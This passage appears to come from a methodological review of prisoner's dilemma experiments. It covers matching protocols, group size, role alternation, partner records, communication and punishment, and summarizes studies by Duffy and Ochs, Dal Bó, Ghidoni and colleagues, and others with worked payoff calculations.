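This deters defection only if the other players would really carry out the threat. A player whose partner has just defected might prefer to keep cooperating in order to slow the spread. Defecting is worth 119 to this player, by the same calculation as before. Now suppose the player cooperates once more and defects after that. With probability 1/3, the partner is the original defector, so the player gets nothing and the group still has two defectors. With probability 2/3, the partner is a cooperator. The player gets 20 points and the partner remains a cooperator, but the original defector turns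 the fourth player, which makes three defectors. With three defectors, the next round and all later ones are worth 1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 10 + 0.9 × 100, or about 107 points, to each of them. Cooperating once more is therefore worth

1/3 × (0 + 0.9 × 119) + 2/3 × (20 + 0.9 × 107) ≈ 113.

Defecting is better by about 6 points, so the threat is credible. By cooperating, the player would immediately lose 10 points, whoever the partner is, and would regain only about 4 by slowing the spread of defection. The player has even less reason to cooperate if defection has already spread further. Defecting is worth 107 points and cooperating 99 if three players have started defecting, and 100 and 90 if all four have.

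In a larger group, a defection takes longer to spread back to the player who started it, which makes defecting more attractive. The next table shows what the first defector can expect at a continuation probability of 0.9, and how high that probability must be before a selfish player would rather cooperate.

| Group | Value of defecting first | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | 120 | 0.50 |
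| Four players | 137 | 0.69 |
| Six players | 145 | 0.74 |

Duffy and Ochs checked every even group size up to 30 and found that, with these payoffs, players could sustain full cooperation at 0.9 in all of them.

Kandori's result requires the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, to be large enough. Otherwise, a player whose partner defected would rather keep cooperating than defect against later partners. Glenn Ellison removed this requirement in 1994 by letting all players see a public random number that determines when the group stops punishing and cooperates again. *Lecture 16* (2023), notes hosted by Northwestern University, summarizes his further results that sufficiently patient players can do without the random number and that the equilibrium survives occasional mistakes.

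Full cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. If everyone expects everyone else to defect, they all defect from the start. Kandori's rule is also fragile, because a single person who always defects will set off the spread of defection in the first round.

When everyone knows the number of rounds, backward induction should rule out this kind of cooperation among selfish players. But Cooper and colleagues point out that players' doubts about one another, as in the reputation theory of Kreps and his co-authors, could restore it even when partners change. Random matching for a fixed number of rounds is therefore not quite the same as a series of one-shot games.

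### Groups of four, groups of six and a turnpike

Ghidoni and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice. They had 218 people at Tilburg University play ten rounds and see the result of each. Some played in random groups of four or six, and others in turnpikes with ten people on each side. Players in the random groups knew their group's size.

T was 210 points, R was 150 and P was 68. S was 30 in the paper's payoff table but 38 in the players' instructions. Either way, K is between 0.45 and 0.48, about the same as in the Iowa game.

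| | Groups of four | Groups of six | Turnpike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 72 | 66 | 80 |
| Re-meeting probability | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Cooperation rate, all rounds | 30% | 16% | 18% |
| Estimated difference from groups of four, round 1 | | −19 points (p = 0.012) | −20 points (p = 0.006) |
| Estimated difference from groups of four, all rounds | | −11 points (p = 0.012) | −9 points (p = 0.057) |

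The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the protocols had no effect. Ghidoni and colleagues describe the overall gap as about 15 points. The raw gaps are 14 and 12 points, but they shrink to 11 and 9 in regressions that allow for group members influencing one another. The p-value for the gap between groups of four and the turnpike is just above the usual 5% threshold.

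The evidence from round 1 is stronger. Players had not yet seen any partner's choice, so experience cannot explain why those in groups of four cooperated about 20 points more. They seem to have anticipated that their choices could affect how others later treated them. Alternatively, people might feel closer to three others than to a larger group.

The last round helps separate these explanations, because by then no one has a later partner to influence. The gap should disappear if players were cooperating for strategic reasons and persist if they felt closer to the group. In that round the gap was not statistically significant, but cooperation had fallen by about 4 points a round on average, which also left less room for a gap.

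Players in groups of four also responded more strongly to their last partner. If that partner had cooperated, they were 21 percentage points more likely to cooperate according to the regression table, or 16 according to the text of the paper. The response was 7 to 9 points weaker under the other two protocols. This makes sense if players were thinking ahead, because the last partner in a group of four has a one-in-three chance of being the next one.

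The theory predicts at least as much cooperation in groups of six as in the turnpike, and the two produced nearly the same cooperation rates. Perhaps a 1/5 chance of meeting the same partner again is too low for people to care about. But there were only 11 groups of six, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Ghidoni and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 23 treatments from 14 published public goods experiments. People contributed about 14 percentage points more of their money in treatments where the chance of meeting at least one current co-player again in the next round was above 20% than in treatments where it was lower. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the studies differed in many ways and the regression adjusts for only one of them, the return on contributions. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the difference persisted in the last round.

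Small matching groups give experimenters more independent observations from the same number of players, because players in different groups cannot influence each other. Seventy-two players can form 18 groups of four but only six groups of 12. However, the groups of four in these results showed cooperation that one-shot games would probably not have produced.

A round robin is a possible compromise. Cooper and colleagues report that using one instead of a turnpike made no difference in an earlier experiment. But that experiment used a coordination game with an added cooperative option that selfish players should never choose, so the result may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma.

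### Fixed pairs against random pairs

Duffy and Ochs tested random partners under conditions more favorable to cooperation. Their supergames had no known last round, and the calculations above show that selfish players could have sustained full cooperation. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played about ten supergames per session, in groups of 14 or six. They either kept the same partner throughout each supergame or got a new random partner in every round.

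| | Fixed pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 players, first round of the session | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| 14 players, all rounds | 54.9% | 7.5% |
| Six players, first round of the session | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| Six players, all rounds | 50.5% | 14.9% |

The players started out about equally cooperative under both protocols. Over the session, cooperation rose in fixed pairs and collapsed in random ones.

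In four more sessions, Duffy and Ochs switched the matching protocol partway through without warning. Groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs stopped almost immediately when partners became random, and groups that had been defecting against random partners cooperated much more as soon as they had fixed ones. Differences between the people in each session cannot explain this, because the same people behaved differently under the two protocols.

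Another treatment suggests why cooperation with random partners failed. Before the supergames, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 players how many of the 13 others in the room would have to cooperate for them to cooperate too in a single game. A third said they would never cooperate. The rest needed an average of eight others to cooperate, or about 62%. In the ordinary random sessions with 14 players, only 43% cooperated in the first round. That was too few for a typical conditional cooperator, and what these players saw afterward gave them even less reason to cooperate.

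The threat in Kandori's theory is supposed to stop anyone from defecting first, but so many players defected unconditionally that defection began at once. In fixed pairs, two conditional cooperators who are paired with each other can keep cooperating whatever the other players do.

Duffy and Ochs conclude that group size made no significant difference. But the random groups of six cooperated about twice as often as the groups of 14, as the theory suggests. With only three sessions of six players and four of 14, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Cooperation rates in individual sessions ranged from 7% to 21% in the smaller groups and from 2% to 17% in the larger ones.

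Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation in groups of four. Their players also met at random and knew only what had happened in their own games, yet cooperation was high and increased with experience. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that cooperation may have been higher because players were more likely to meet again, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

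| | Duffy and Ochs | Camera and Casari |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 14 or 6 | 4 |
| Re-meeting probability | 1/13 or 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Continuation probability | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Expected rounds in a supergame | 10 | 20 |
| T, R, P, S | 30, 20, 10, 0 | 30, 25, 10, 5 |
| K | 0.33 | 0.60 |

All these differences favor cooperation in the groups of four. The payoffs alone have a large effect on the continuation probability theoretically needed to sustain full cooperation. In *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari calculate a threshold of 0.443 for a group of four with the payoffs in the right-hand column. With Duffy and Ochs's payoffs, a group of the same size would need 0.69. To isolate the effect of group size, an experimenter would have to keep the payoffs and the continuation probability the same.

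Most players in groups of four did not follow Kandori's rule either. In an earlier study, Camera, Casari and Bigoni found that the behavior of only one player in four was consistent with permanent defection after a partner's first defection. The theory shows that random partners can cooperate for selfish reasons, but it does not describe very well how people do it.

In the Pittsburgh results, random matching in a group of 14 produced very little cooperation, even with long supergames and no known end. One large matching group is therefore a reasonable substitute for an experimenter who wants one-shot behavior when a turnpike would require too many people. It is certainly better than several groups of four.

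### What meeting the same partner again adds

The Iowa players cooperated more than twice as often with a fixed partner (52% and 57%) as in the last ten one-shot games (22%). Differences in practice are unlikely to explain the gap, because Cooper and colleagues had the players in fixed pairs play ten one-shot games first, so that both groups had similar experience when the comparison began.

James Andreoni and John Miller found a similar pattern in an experiment published in 1993. They looked at average rates and saw support for the reputation theory, whereas Cooper and colleagues rejected it after looking at individual pairs.

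Players with a fixed partner have both a longer relationship and a future to protect. To separate these effects, Dal Bó (2002), in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, compared supergames that ended at random with games that had a known number of rounds and the same average length. He recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair played one supergame together, and a turnpike rotation then assigned new partners, so choices could not carry over from one supergame to another. The rates below exclude the first three supergames under each set of rules.

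| Average number of rounds | Continuation probability | Cooperation, random ending | Cooperation, known ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 3/4 | 38% | 21% |

The length of the game alone does not explain the increase in cooperation. Players cooperated no more in two rounds with a known end than in one, while a 50% chance of continuing nearly tripled cooperation. With four rounds, players cooperated almost twice as often if they did not know which round would be the last.

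The differences were already visible in the first round of a supergame. Players cooperated in 9% of first rounds when there was no chance of another, 31% when the chance was 1/2 and 46% when it was 3/4. When players knew the game would last four rounds, cooperation began at 35% but dropped to 11% by the last round, about the same as in one-shot games.

Dal Bó also tested whether players respond to the exact incentives. In a fixed pair, a selfish player who expects the partner to defect forever after a defection should cooperate if the continuation probability is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Half the sessions used payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, for which this threshold is 0.54. The other half used 100, 75, 45 and 10, for which it is 0.45. At a continuation probability of 1/2, which is between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of games with the first set of payoffs and 19% with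 the second. In one-shot games, the second set had produced slightly less mutual cooperation than the first, so the higher value of R does not explain the difference by itself.

These comparisons don't show why people cooperate less in one-shot games. They may have cooperated in repeated games only to encourage their partner, or they may expect their partner to stop cooperating. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these explanations. In the main treatment, 30 pairs played a game in which one player moved first. The payoffs were 33, 22, 15 and 10, and the continuation probability was 0.6, slightly too low for purely selfish players to sustain cooperation.

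As in the Verona experiment, second movers stated in advance how they would respond. In every round they did this for four cases, depending on whether the first mover cooperated or defected and whether the round was the last. Anyone who returned cooperation only when the game would continue must have done so with later rounds in mind.

| Second mover's strategy | Share of strategies | Share of all cooperative choices |
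|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 44% | 0% |
| Returns cooperation only if the game continues | 33% | 57% |
| Returns cooperation even in the last round | 6% | 14% |
| Always cooperates | 5% | 17% |
| Other | 13% | 12% |

More than half of the second movers' cooperation was strategic. First and second movers together cooperated 48% of the time when the game was going to continue and 15% when it was not.

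Having players answer for both cases side by side could have exaggerated the contrast. In two control treatments, Reuben and Suetens instead told players before each round whether it was the last. Cooperation fell in the last round from 39% to 25% in one treatment and from 42% to 20% in the other. They found no significant differences between the treatments, but with 30 pairs in each, they could have missed a fairly large one. The strategic share may therefore be somewhat smaller than the main treatment suggests.

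The payoffs probably also help explain why so few people returned cooperation in the last round. Second movers did so in 21% of cases in the main treatment, whereas 78% of the students in Verona were conditional cooperators in a game with no later rounds. In Verona, defecting against a cooperator gained a player €4, less than half the €9 that each player gained from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the game with payoffs of 33, 22, 15 and 10 points, defecting against a cooperator gained 11 points, while mutual cooperation gained each player only 7.

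## Alternating the row and column roles

In each pair, one partner is the row player and the other is the column player. In a symmetric game with simultaneous choices, the roles differ only in how a player reads the payoff table, and defection is dominant in both.

### Reading the table in each role

Cooper and colleagues gave their Iowa students a separate table of their own points for each role. The options had numbers instead of names. R1 and C1 meant defection, and R2 and C2 meant cooperation.

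| Row player's points | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 350 | 1000 |
| **R2** | 0 | 800 |

| Column player's points | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 350 | 0 |
| **R2** | 1000 | 800 |

The row player should compare payoffs down each column, and the column player should compare them along each row. Both players then compare 350 with 0 and 1000 with 800, and option 1 gives the higher payoff each time. A column player who compares down the columns by mistake sees 1000 below 350 and 800 below 0, so option 2, which is cooperation, looks better both times. A row player who compares along the rows makes the same error. If players make this mistake more often in one role, the cooperation rate for that role will be too high.

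Alternating the roles spreads any effects of the display evenly across players. If Anna always played as row and Ben always as column, a difference between their cooperation rates could come from the display. Alternation also gives all players the same experience, since everyone plays both roles.

Alternating the roles does not balance the order of the options. Defection was option 1 in both Iowa roles, so a student who tended to pick the first option would have defected too often in either role. An experimenter has to deal with this separately, for example by randomizing the order of the options for each player.

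Instead of alternating roles, an experiment can show every player the table as the row player. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this with 150 students at a Californian university. Each student chose top or bottom, saw the partner's choice as left or right, and read payoffs marked "You" and "Other". In a symmetric game, both partners then see the same screen, and nobody has to switch between two ways of reading it. This is simpler for a new experiment with equal payoffs. Alternation makes more sense for repeating the Iowa experiment or for showing everyone one common table.

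### A schedule of roles

With an even number of games, players can swap roles after each one. In a turnpike, where red players meet only blue players, the red players can take the row role in odd-numbered games and the blue players in even-numbered ones. Over 20 games, everyone plays ten in each role. The last ten games contain five of each, so an analyst can drop the first ten and still have equal numbers. Playing ten games as row and then ten as column would give the same totals, but each player would be more experienced by the time they took the second role.

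Strict alternation is harder if anyone can meet anyone. Among three players who all meet one another, at least two must start in the same role. If those two play every round, they will always be due for the same role, so one of them must break the alternation when they meet. The experimenter could pair only players due for opposite roles, but each player would then meet only half the group. In a group of 20, this raises the chance of meeting the same partner in the next game from 1/19 to 1/10. A better solution is to give the row role to whichever partner has had it less often, and toss a coin if they are tied. Tossing a coin every time would give only about 18% of players the row role in exactly 10 of 20 games.

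An odd number of players makes strict alternation possible again, because someone sits out each round. Cooper and colleagues used groups of 11 for the ten practice games before their repeated games. Here is a schedule for five players, with the row player first in each pair.

| Round | Pairs | Sits out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E–B, C–D | A |
| 2 | A–C, D–E | B |
| 3 | E–A, B–D | C |
| 4 | A–B, C–E | D |
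| 5 | D–A, B–C | E |

Everyone meets everyone else once and alternates between the roles, apart from the round they miss.

An odd number of games leaves each player with one more game in one role than in the other. The easiest remedy is to add or remove a game. If that is impossible, the harm is usually small. For example, if people cooperate 10 percentage points more often as row players, those who play eight of 15 games as row players would have cooperation rates only about 0.7 points higher than those who play seven. Averaging each player's row and column cooperation rates removes this difference.

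### Checking for a role effect

The last ten rounds of the Iowa one-shot games comprised 200 games.

| | Column player cooperated | Column player defected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperated** | 6.5% | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| **Row player defected** | 16.0% | 62.0% | 78.0% |
| **Total** | 22.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

Row players cooperated in 6.5 + 15.5 = 22.0% of games and column players in 6.5 + 16.0 = 22.5%. (Cooper and colleagues do not state whose choice comes first in their list of outcomes. The table follows the usual order, and the opposite order would only swap the two rates.)

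Games in which both players or neither cooperated contribute equally to the two rates, so any difference between the rates comes from the other 63 games. The row player was the only cooperator in 31 of them and the column player in 32, the most even split possible.

The check can still miss a modest effect. If we treat the games as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the column rate minus the row rate runs from about −7 to 8 points. If one column player in ten had misread the table and cooperated by mistake, the column rate would have risen by about 8 points. An analyst with the raw data could improve the check by subtracting each student's column rate from their row rate and averaging the 40 differences, so that lasting differences between students cancel out.

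Cooperation rates can differ between row and column players even when the roles exist only in the analysis. In Schneider and Shields's four symmetric games, the students they classed as row and column players saw identical payoffs, but the two groups' cooperation rates differed by 1 to 4 points.

### Unequal payoffs

Roles matter more if the payoffs depend on them. Schneider and Shields also included two games in which mutual cooperation paid the column player more than the row player. In the first, it paid the row player $4 and the column player $6, while T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1 for both. In the second, all payoffs were five times as large. Each student had the same role in both games, with 75 students in each role, and learned no results until the end.

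| Payoffs for mutual cooperation (row, column) | Row players who cooperated | Column players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| $4, $4 | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| $6, $6 | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| $4, $6 | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| $20, $20 | 30.7% | 29.3% |
| $20, $30 | 28.0% | 22.7% |

Row players could earn $4 from mutual cooperation in both the first and third games. They cooperated 13 points less when their partner would get $6 instead of $4. People who want to maximize the pair's total earnings should have cooperated more, because the total rose from $8 to $10. People who care about the worse-off player should not have changed their choice, since the lower payoff was still $4. A dislike of inequality does predict the fall. Schneider and Shields model it by giving a player who receives x while the partner receives y a utility of

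(1 − α)x − α|x − y|,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the player cares about inequality. Raising the partner's payoff from $4 to $6 reduces the row player's utility from mutual cooperation by 2α.

Despite their extra $2, the column players cooperated about as often as when both players got $4, and 15 percentage points less often than when both got $6.

These falls are stronger evidence than the 12-point gap between the roles in the $4, $6 game, because they are changes in the same people's choices across games and both are statistically significant. The gap is between two groups of 75 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 27 points. In the game with payoffs five times as large, the column players cooperated less than the row players, so the experiment does not show that the better-paid role generally cooperates more. *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous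 and sequential prisoner's dilemma games* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2007) also found that unequal payoffs reduced cooperation when players chose simultaneously.

Alternating the roles would change what such an experiment measures. A player who always cooperated, and whose partners did too, would receive $4 in half the games and $6 in the other half, an average of $5. Someone who dislikes lasting inequality might accept this but refuse to receive $4 every time. To study lasting inequality, an experimenter should keep the roles fixed.

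### When one player moves first

A second mover who sees the first mover's choice can cooperate without risking S. The first mover still takes that risk, but may hope that cooperating will encourage the partner to do the same. The two roles therefore need separate cooperation rates even when the payoffs are symmetric.

*The effect of sequentiality on cooperation in repeated games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2020) compared sequential and simultaneous choice with 540 participants in Valencia. Everyone played 50 supergames, each with one partner. In the sequential version, the computer redrew the roles before each supergame, partly because playing both roles should help people understand the game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R and the continuation probability varied. The table shows first-round cooperation in the last 20 supergames.

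| R | Continuation probability | Simultaneous players | First movers | Second movers after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 43.9% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 15.8% | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 51.0% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 24.8% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 78.5% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, moving in sequence raised the overall cooperation rate by 38 to 41 percentage points. Selfish players could sustain cooperation in these games, but cooperating was risky when neither player could see the other's choice first. Moving in sequence made little difference when cooperation was already very common or very rare.

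The first row shows why an analyst should not simply pool the roles. The overall cooperation rate in the sequential version was 7%, but second movers returned cooperation 43.9% of the time. They rarely had the chance because few first movers cooperated. The 43.9% is therefore uncertain, with a standard error of 11 points, and a few people made most of the cooperative choices it counts.

These were repeated games, and the effect can be much smaller in one-shot games. In Schneider and Shields's symmetric game with $6 for mutual cooperation, 50% of students cooperated when both chose at once. In the sequential version, 52% cooperated as first movers. As second movers, 57% cooperated when the first mover had cooperated and 4% when the first mover had defected. The large gap between the last two rates fits Clark and Sefton's finding in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (2001) that the first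 mover's choice influenced cooperation more than any other factor they studied.

An experiment can collect data on both roles without having players alternate. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, asked each player what they would do as first mover and as second mover, then drew the roles that counted for payment. They also randomized which question came first. Neither this order nor the labels on the options had a significant effect on conditional cooperation.

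One player might also move first without the other seeing the choice. In theory this is the same as choosing simultaneously, but knowing the order might change what players expect of each other, and therefore what conditional cooperators do. An experimenter can avoid this problem by having both players choose at the same time, or by not telling them who chose first.

When players alternate between the row and column roles, both still choose in every game, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. This differs from a game with alternating moves, in which only one player acts at a time, after seeing the other's latest move.

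### Conventions based on roles

Partners who meet only once have no shared history they can use to decide whose turn it is to defect. Role labels could solve this problem, because both players know who is the row player. A group could follow the convention "row defects, column cooperates". With alternating roles, each player would then earn T in half the games and S in the other half, an average of (T + S)/2.

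The condition 2R > T + S ensures that the average of T and S is lower than R. With the Iowa payoffs, each player would average (1000 + 0)/2 = 500 points a game under the convention, compared with 800 from mutual cooperation. The earlier example of T = 1000, R = 400, P = 350 and S = 0 fails the condition, and each player would average 500 points under the convention but only 400 from mutual cooperation.

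Selfish players would not follow the convention with either set of payoffs, because each would gain 350 points by defecting as the column player.

If people followed it, the usual measures would be misleading. Every player would have an individual cooperation rate of 50%, even though no pair ever cooperated mutually. The role check would reveal the pattern, because the cooperation rate would be zero for row players and 100% for column players.

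Fixed pairs sometimes learn to take turns when doing so earns them more. In *Cooperation and turn taking in finitely-repeated prisoners' dilemmas*, Sibly and Tisdell (2023) modified the payoffs so that taking turns earned a pair the most. Half the pairs took turns, and 37.5% continued to the final round. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues observed the same behavior in a related game about choosing between two roads, although one typical pair needed about 220 rounds to settle into it. They expect turn-taking in any prisoner's dilemma with T + S > 2R that continues for long enough. Players in both experiments kept the same partner, so the results do not show whether strangers would coordinate on role labels. Choosing payoffs with 2R > T + S removes the incentive to take turns.

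## Deciding what players know and whether they can talk

In the Iowa experiment, players knew nothing about their partners and could not contact them, so a conditional cooperator had to guess how likely a stranger was to cooperate. An experimenter can make the guess easier by showing players their partner's record or letting partners talk, and can also let players punish or reward each other. The name given to the game may also affect what people do.

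### Showing players their partner's record

Without a record of past choices, only the partner who suffers a defection can respond to it, and the two may never meet again. A record lets the defector's later partners respond too. If they cooperate with people who have cooperated and defect against the rest, even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate now.

Duffy and Ochs tested two ways of giving players limited information about their partners' past play, in supergames with random partners and groups of 14. In one treatment, players saw what their partner had done in the previous round. In the other, they saw the average payoff of the two players in the partner's previous game. The payoffs were 30, 20, 10 and 0, so an average of 20 meant that both had cooperated, and an average of 10 meant that both had defected. An average of 15 meant that one of them had defected, but did not show which.

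| Information about the partner | Sessions | Cooperation, first half | Cooperation, second half | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Average payoff in last game | 4 | 18.6% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| Last action | 3 | 19.8% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Cooperation more than doubled with either record, but remained far below the 54.9% in fixed pairs. The increase was statistically significant for the average payoff but not for the last action, although the two cooperation rates were almost identical. The last-action treatment had only three sessions, with cooperation rates from 9% to 28%, so the experiment does not show that one record works better than the other.

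Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*, tested longer records with 192 students at Osaka University. The students played online in random groups of four, with payoffs of 35, 30, 15 and 5 and a continuation probability of 14/15. One treatment showed the partner's last five actions. Another also showed what the partner's own partners had done in those rounds, so players could see whom a defection had hurt.

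| Information about the partner | Cooperation, first rounds | Cooperation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| Last five actions | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Last five actions and past partners' actions | 63.6% | 58.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though with four sessions per treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The students still seem to have paid attention to the records. Kamei and colleagues estimated which strategies best explained the students' choices. Without a record, 61% copied their last partner's choice (tit for tat). With a record, 36% or 58%, depending on the treatment, based their choice on their partner's record, and tit for tat became much less common. The records mostly changed how people cooperated. In every treatment, between 16% and 22% always defected.

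Camera and Casari found that giving players information could increase cooperation. They ran several treatments, each with 40 players in random groups of four. Cooperation was high when players could see the identity number and full history of everyone in their group. A list of all the group's actions without identities did not have this effect.

Identity numbers probably mattered because they let players recognize each other. Players tended to defect against people who had cheated them before and ignore how a partner had treated others. Over an average of 20 rounds, a player met each of the other three about seven times. With identity numbers, this is more like playing three fixed partners in turn than meeting strangers, so the result may not apply to people who meet only once.

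Information about a partner can even reduce cooperation. Kamei (2019), in *The Perverse Costly Signaling Effect on Cooperation*, had players decide how much to donate to the British Red Cross and then showed each donation to the player's partner. The donations significantly reduced cooperation.

### Which payoffs make a record useful

A record creates a problem for anyone who wants to punish a defector. Suppose Alice sees that Bob defected in the last round. If she defects against him, her next partner will see that she defected, but not that she was punishing Bob.

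Let v be the number of points that a defection costs a player in later games, because future partners see it and some of them defect in response. A selfish player will cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate if v is larger than T − R, the immediate gain from defecting. The same player will defect against a partner who is sure to defect if v is smaller than P − S. To do both, the player needs

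T − R < v < P − S.

This is the condition for a conditional cooperator in the warm-glow model, with the value of a good reputation in place of the satisfaction w. It can hold only if T − R is smaller than P − S, that is, if g < l.

In Duffy and Ochs's game, both gaps are 10 points, so no value of v satisfies the condition. Suppose players see only the last action and always defect against someone who has just defected. A player who defects then loses 20 points in the next round, which takes place with probability 0.9, so v is 18. This deters players from defecting against a cooperator, but also from punishing a defector. If they stop punishing, v falls to zero and everyone has a reason to defect. For v to be exactly 10, partners would have to punish 56% of defections. Players would then be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but strangers are unlikely to settle on such a precise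 rate.

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) develops this reasoning into a full theory. In the model, people from a very large population meet at random and see a few of their partner's past actions. A small fraction of the population follows fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs. If g > l, the only stable outcome is that everyone else always defects, however many actions they see. If g < l, people who see at least two actions can sustain full cooperation. They cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and defect if they see two or more. Seeing a single action is enough only if g is at most 1.

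The condition changes if players also see what their partner's past opponents did. Cooperation is then stable only if g < (l + 1)/2. The table applies both conditions to four games, assuming that players see at least two past games.

| Game | g | l | Can seeing the partner's actions sustain cooperation? | Can seeing both players' actions sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 0.44 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
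| Duffy and Ochs | 1.00 | 1.00 | Borderline | Borderline |
| Camera and Casari | 0.33 | 0.33 | Borderline | Yes |
| Kamei and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |

The theory fits the weak effect of records in Duffy and Ochs's game, but it does not predict that records will help in every game marked "yes" in the table, because universal defection is also an equilibrium in all of these games. In groups of four, players can in theory sustain full cooperation without any record, so Kamei and colleagues had no firm reason to expect records to increase cooperation.

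A record can also avoid Alice's problem by leaving out justified defections. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can be stable in any prisoner's dilemma if people see only how their partner treated cooperators. Stahl (2013) used a similar idea in an experiment that Kamei and colleagues describe. Every player had a color, which changed from green to purple if they defected against a green partner but not a purple one. The colors increased cooperation. People can also make this distinction themselves. In Gong and Yang's *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, most players responded to information about the circumstances of a partner's past choices.

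Any record of past choices gives players a reputation to protect, which is a problem for an experimenter who wants one-shot games. Even a turnpike cannot prevent this, because later partners can read about a player's earlier choice without having met anyone affected by it.

### Letting players talk

Talking does not change the payoffs, so defection remains dominant. A selfish player can promise to cooperate and then defect, and a selfish partner should expect this, so in theory talking should make no difference.

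In practice, letting players talk makes a large difference to cooperation. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined more than 100 experimental treatments from 1958 to 1992. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by about 45 percentage points in one-shot games and 40 points in repeated ones. The effect therefore does not depend on players meeting again within the experiment.

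In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) analyzed 45 effects of communication on cooperation and found an average d of 1.01, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For a choice between cooperating and defecting, a d of 1 is roughly the difference between cooperation rates of 28% and 72%. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (d = 1.21) than written messages (d = 0.46).

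Promises can work without enforcement if some people dislike breaking them. Suppose that breaking a promise feels as bad as losing k points. In the Iowa game, a player who has promised to cooperate will do so if

w + k > 200q + 350(1 − q).

A player with w = 150 would normally always defect, but if k is 100, the same player will keep a promise to cooperate when q, the probability that the partner cooperates, is above 2/3. The partner's promise may also raise q. Both effects require enough people to take promises seriously, since otherwise players can't use a promise to predict what a partner will do.

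Face-to-face discussion lets players make promises, but it also shows them who their partner is, so the game is no longer anonymous. They may come to like their partner and may expect to run into them after the experiment. Many of the experiments also used groups larger than two, and Balliet found stronger effects in larger groups. The average may therefore overstate the effect for pairs who exchange written messages.

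An experimenter can study promises between changing partners by letting each pair exchange anonymous messages before their game and closing the channel afterward. A discussion among everyone in the room is a different treatment, because the whole session might agree to cooperate. The players' later choices would then share a common cause, even if no two players met twice.

### Punishment and reward

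A fine can remove the temptation to defect. In the Iowa game, if defection were always fined, a fine of more than 200 points would make it unprofitable to defect against a cooperator, and a fine of more than 350 would make cooperation dominant.

However, someone has to impose the fine. If punishing costs money and the players will never meet again, a selfish player will not punish, so the threat will not deter a selfish partner. It works only if enough people are willing to pay to punish.

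Bigoni and colleagues tested this with students in random groups of four. The payoffs were 30, 25, 10 and 5. In one treatment, players could spend 5 points after each game to take 10 from their partner. Cooperation was about 57% without this option and 71% with it. In the first round of each supergame, the rates were 73.5% and 84.5%.

By their estimates, punishment was just common enough to cancel the immediate gain from defection. About 54% of the students' strategies involved punishing a partner who defected while the student cooperated. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earned an average of about 30 − 0.54 × 10 = 24.6 points, slightly less than the 25 points for cooperating. Each punishment also destroyed 15 points, so a higher cooperation rate does not necessarily mean that players earn more.

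The evidence from other experiments is broader but includes few prisoner's dilemmas. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 effects, 139 from public goods games and only 19 from the prisoner's dilemma. Punishment had an average effect of d = 0.70 and reward 0.51, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both worked best when the same people kept playing together.

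| Type of game | Effect of punishment (d) | Effect of reward (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Played once | 0.32 (0.20 to 0.43) | 0.16 (−0.03 to 0.35) |
| Repeated, with new groups each round | 0.62 (0.35 to 0.90) | No studies |
| Repeated, with the same group | 0.92 (0.78 to 1.07) | 0.81 (0.55 to 1.07) |

The contrast was sharper among studies that used the same basic procedure, in which players contribute to a public good and can then pay to punish each other. The effect in these studies was 1.02 in fixed groups and 0.37 in reshuffled ones. This makes sense if people who stay together learn who punishes and change their behavior to avoid being punished. But the studies that reshuffled groups may also have differed in other ways.

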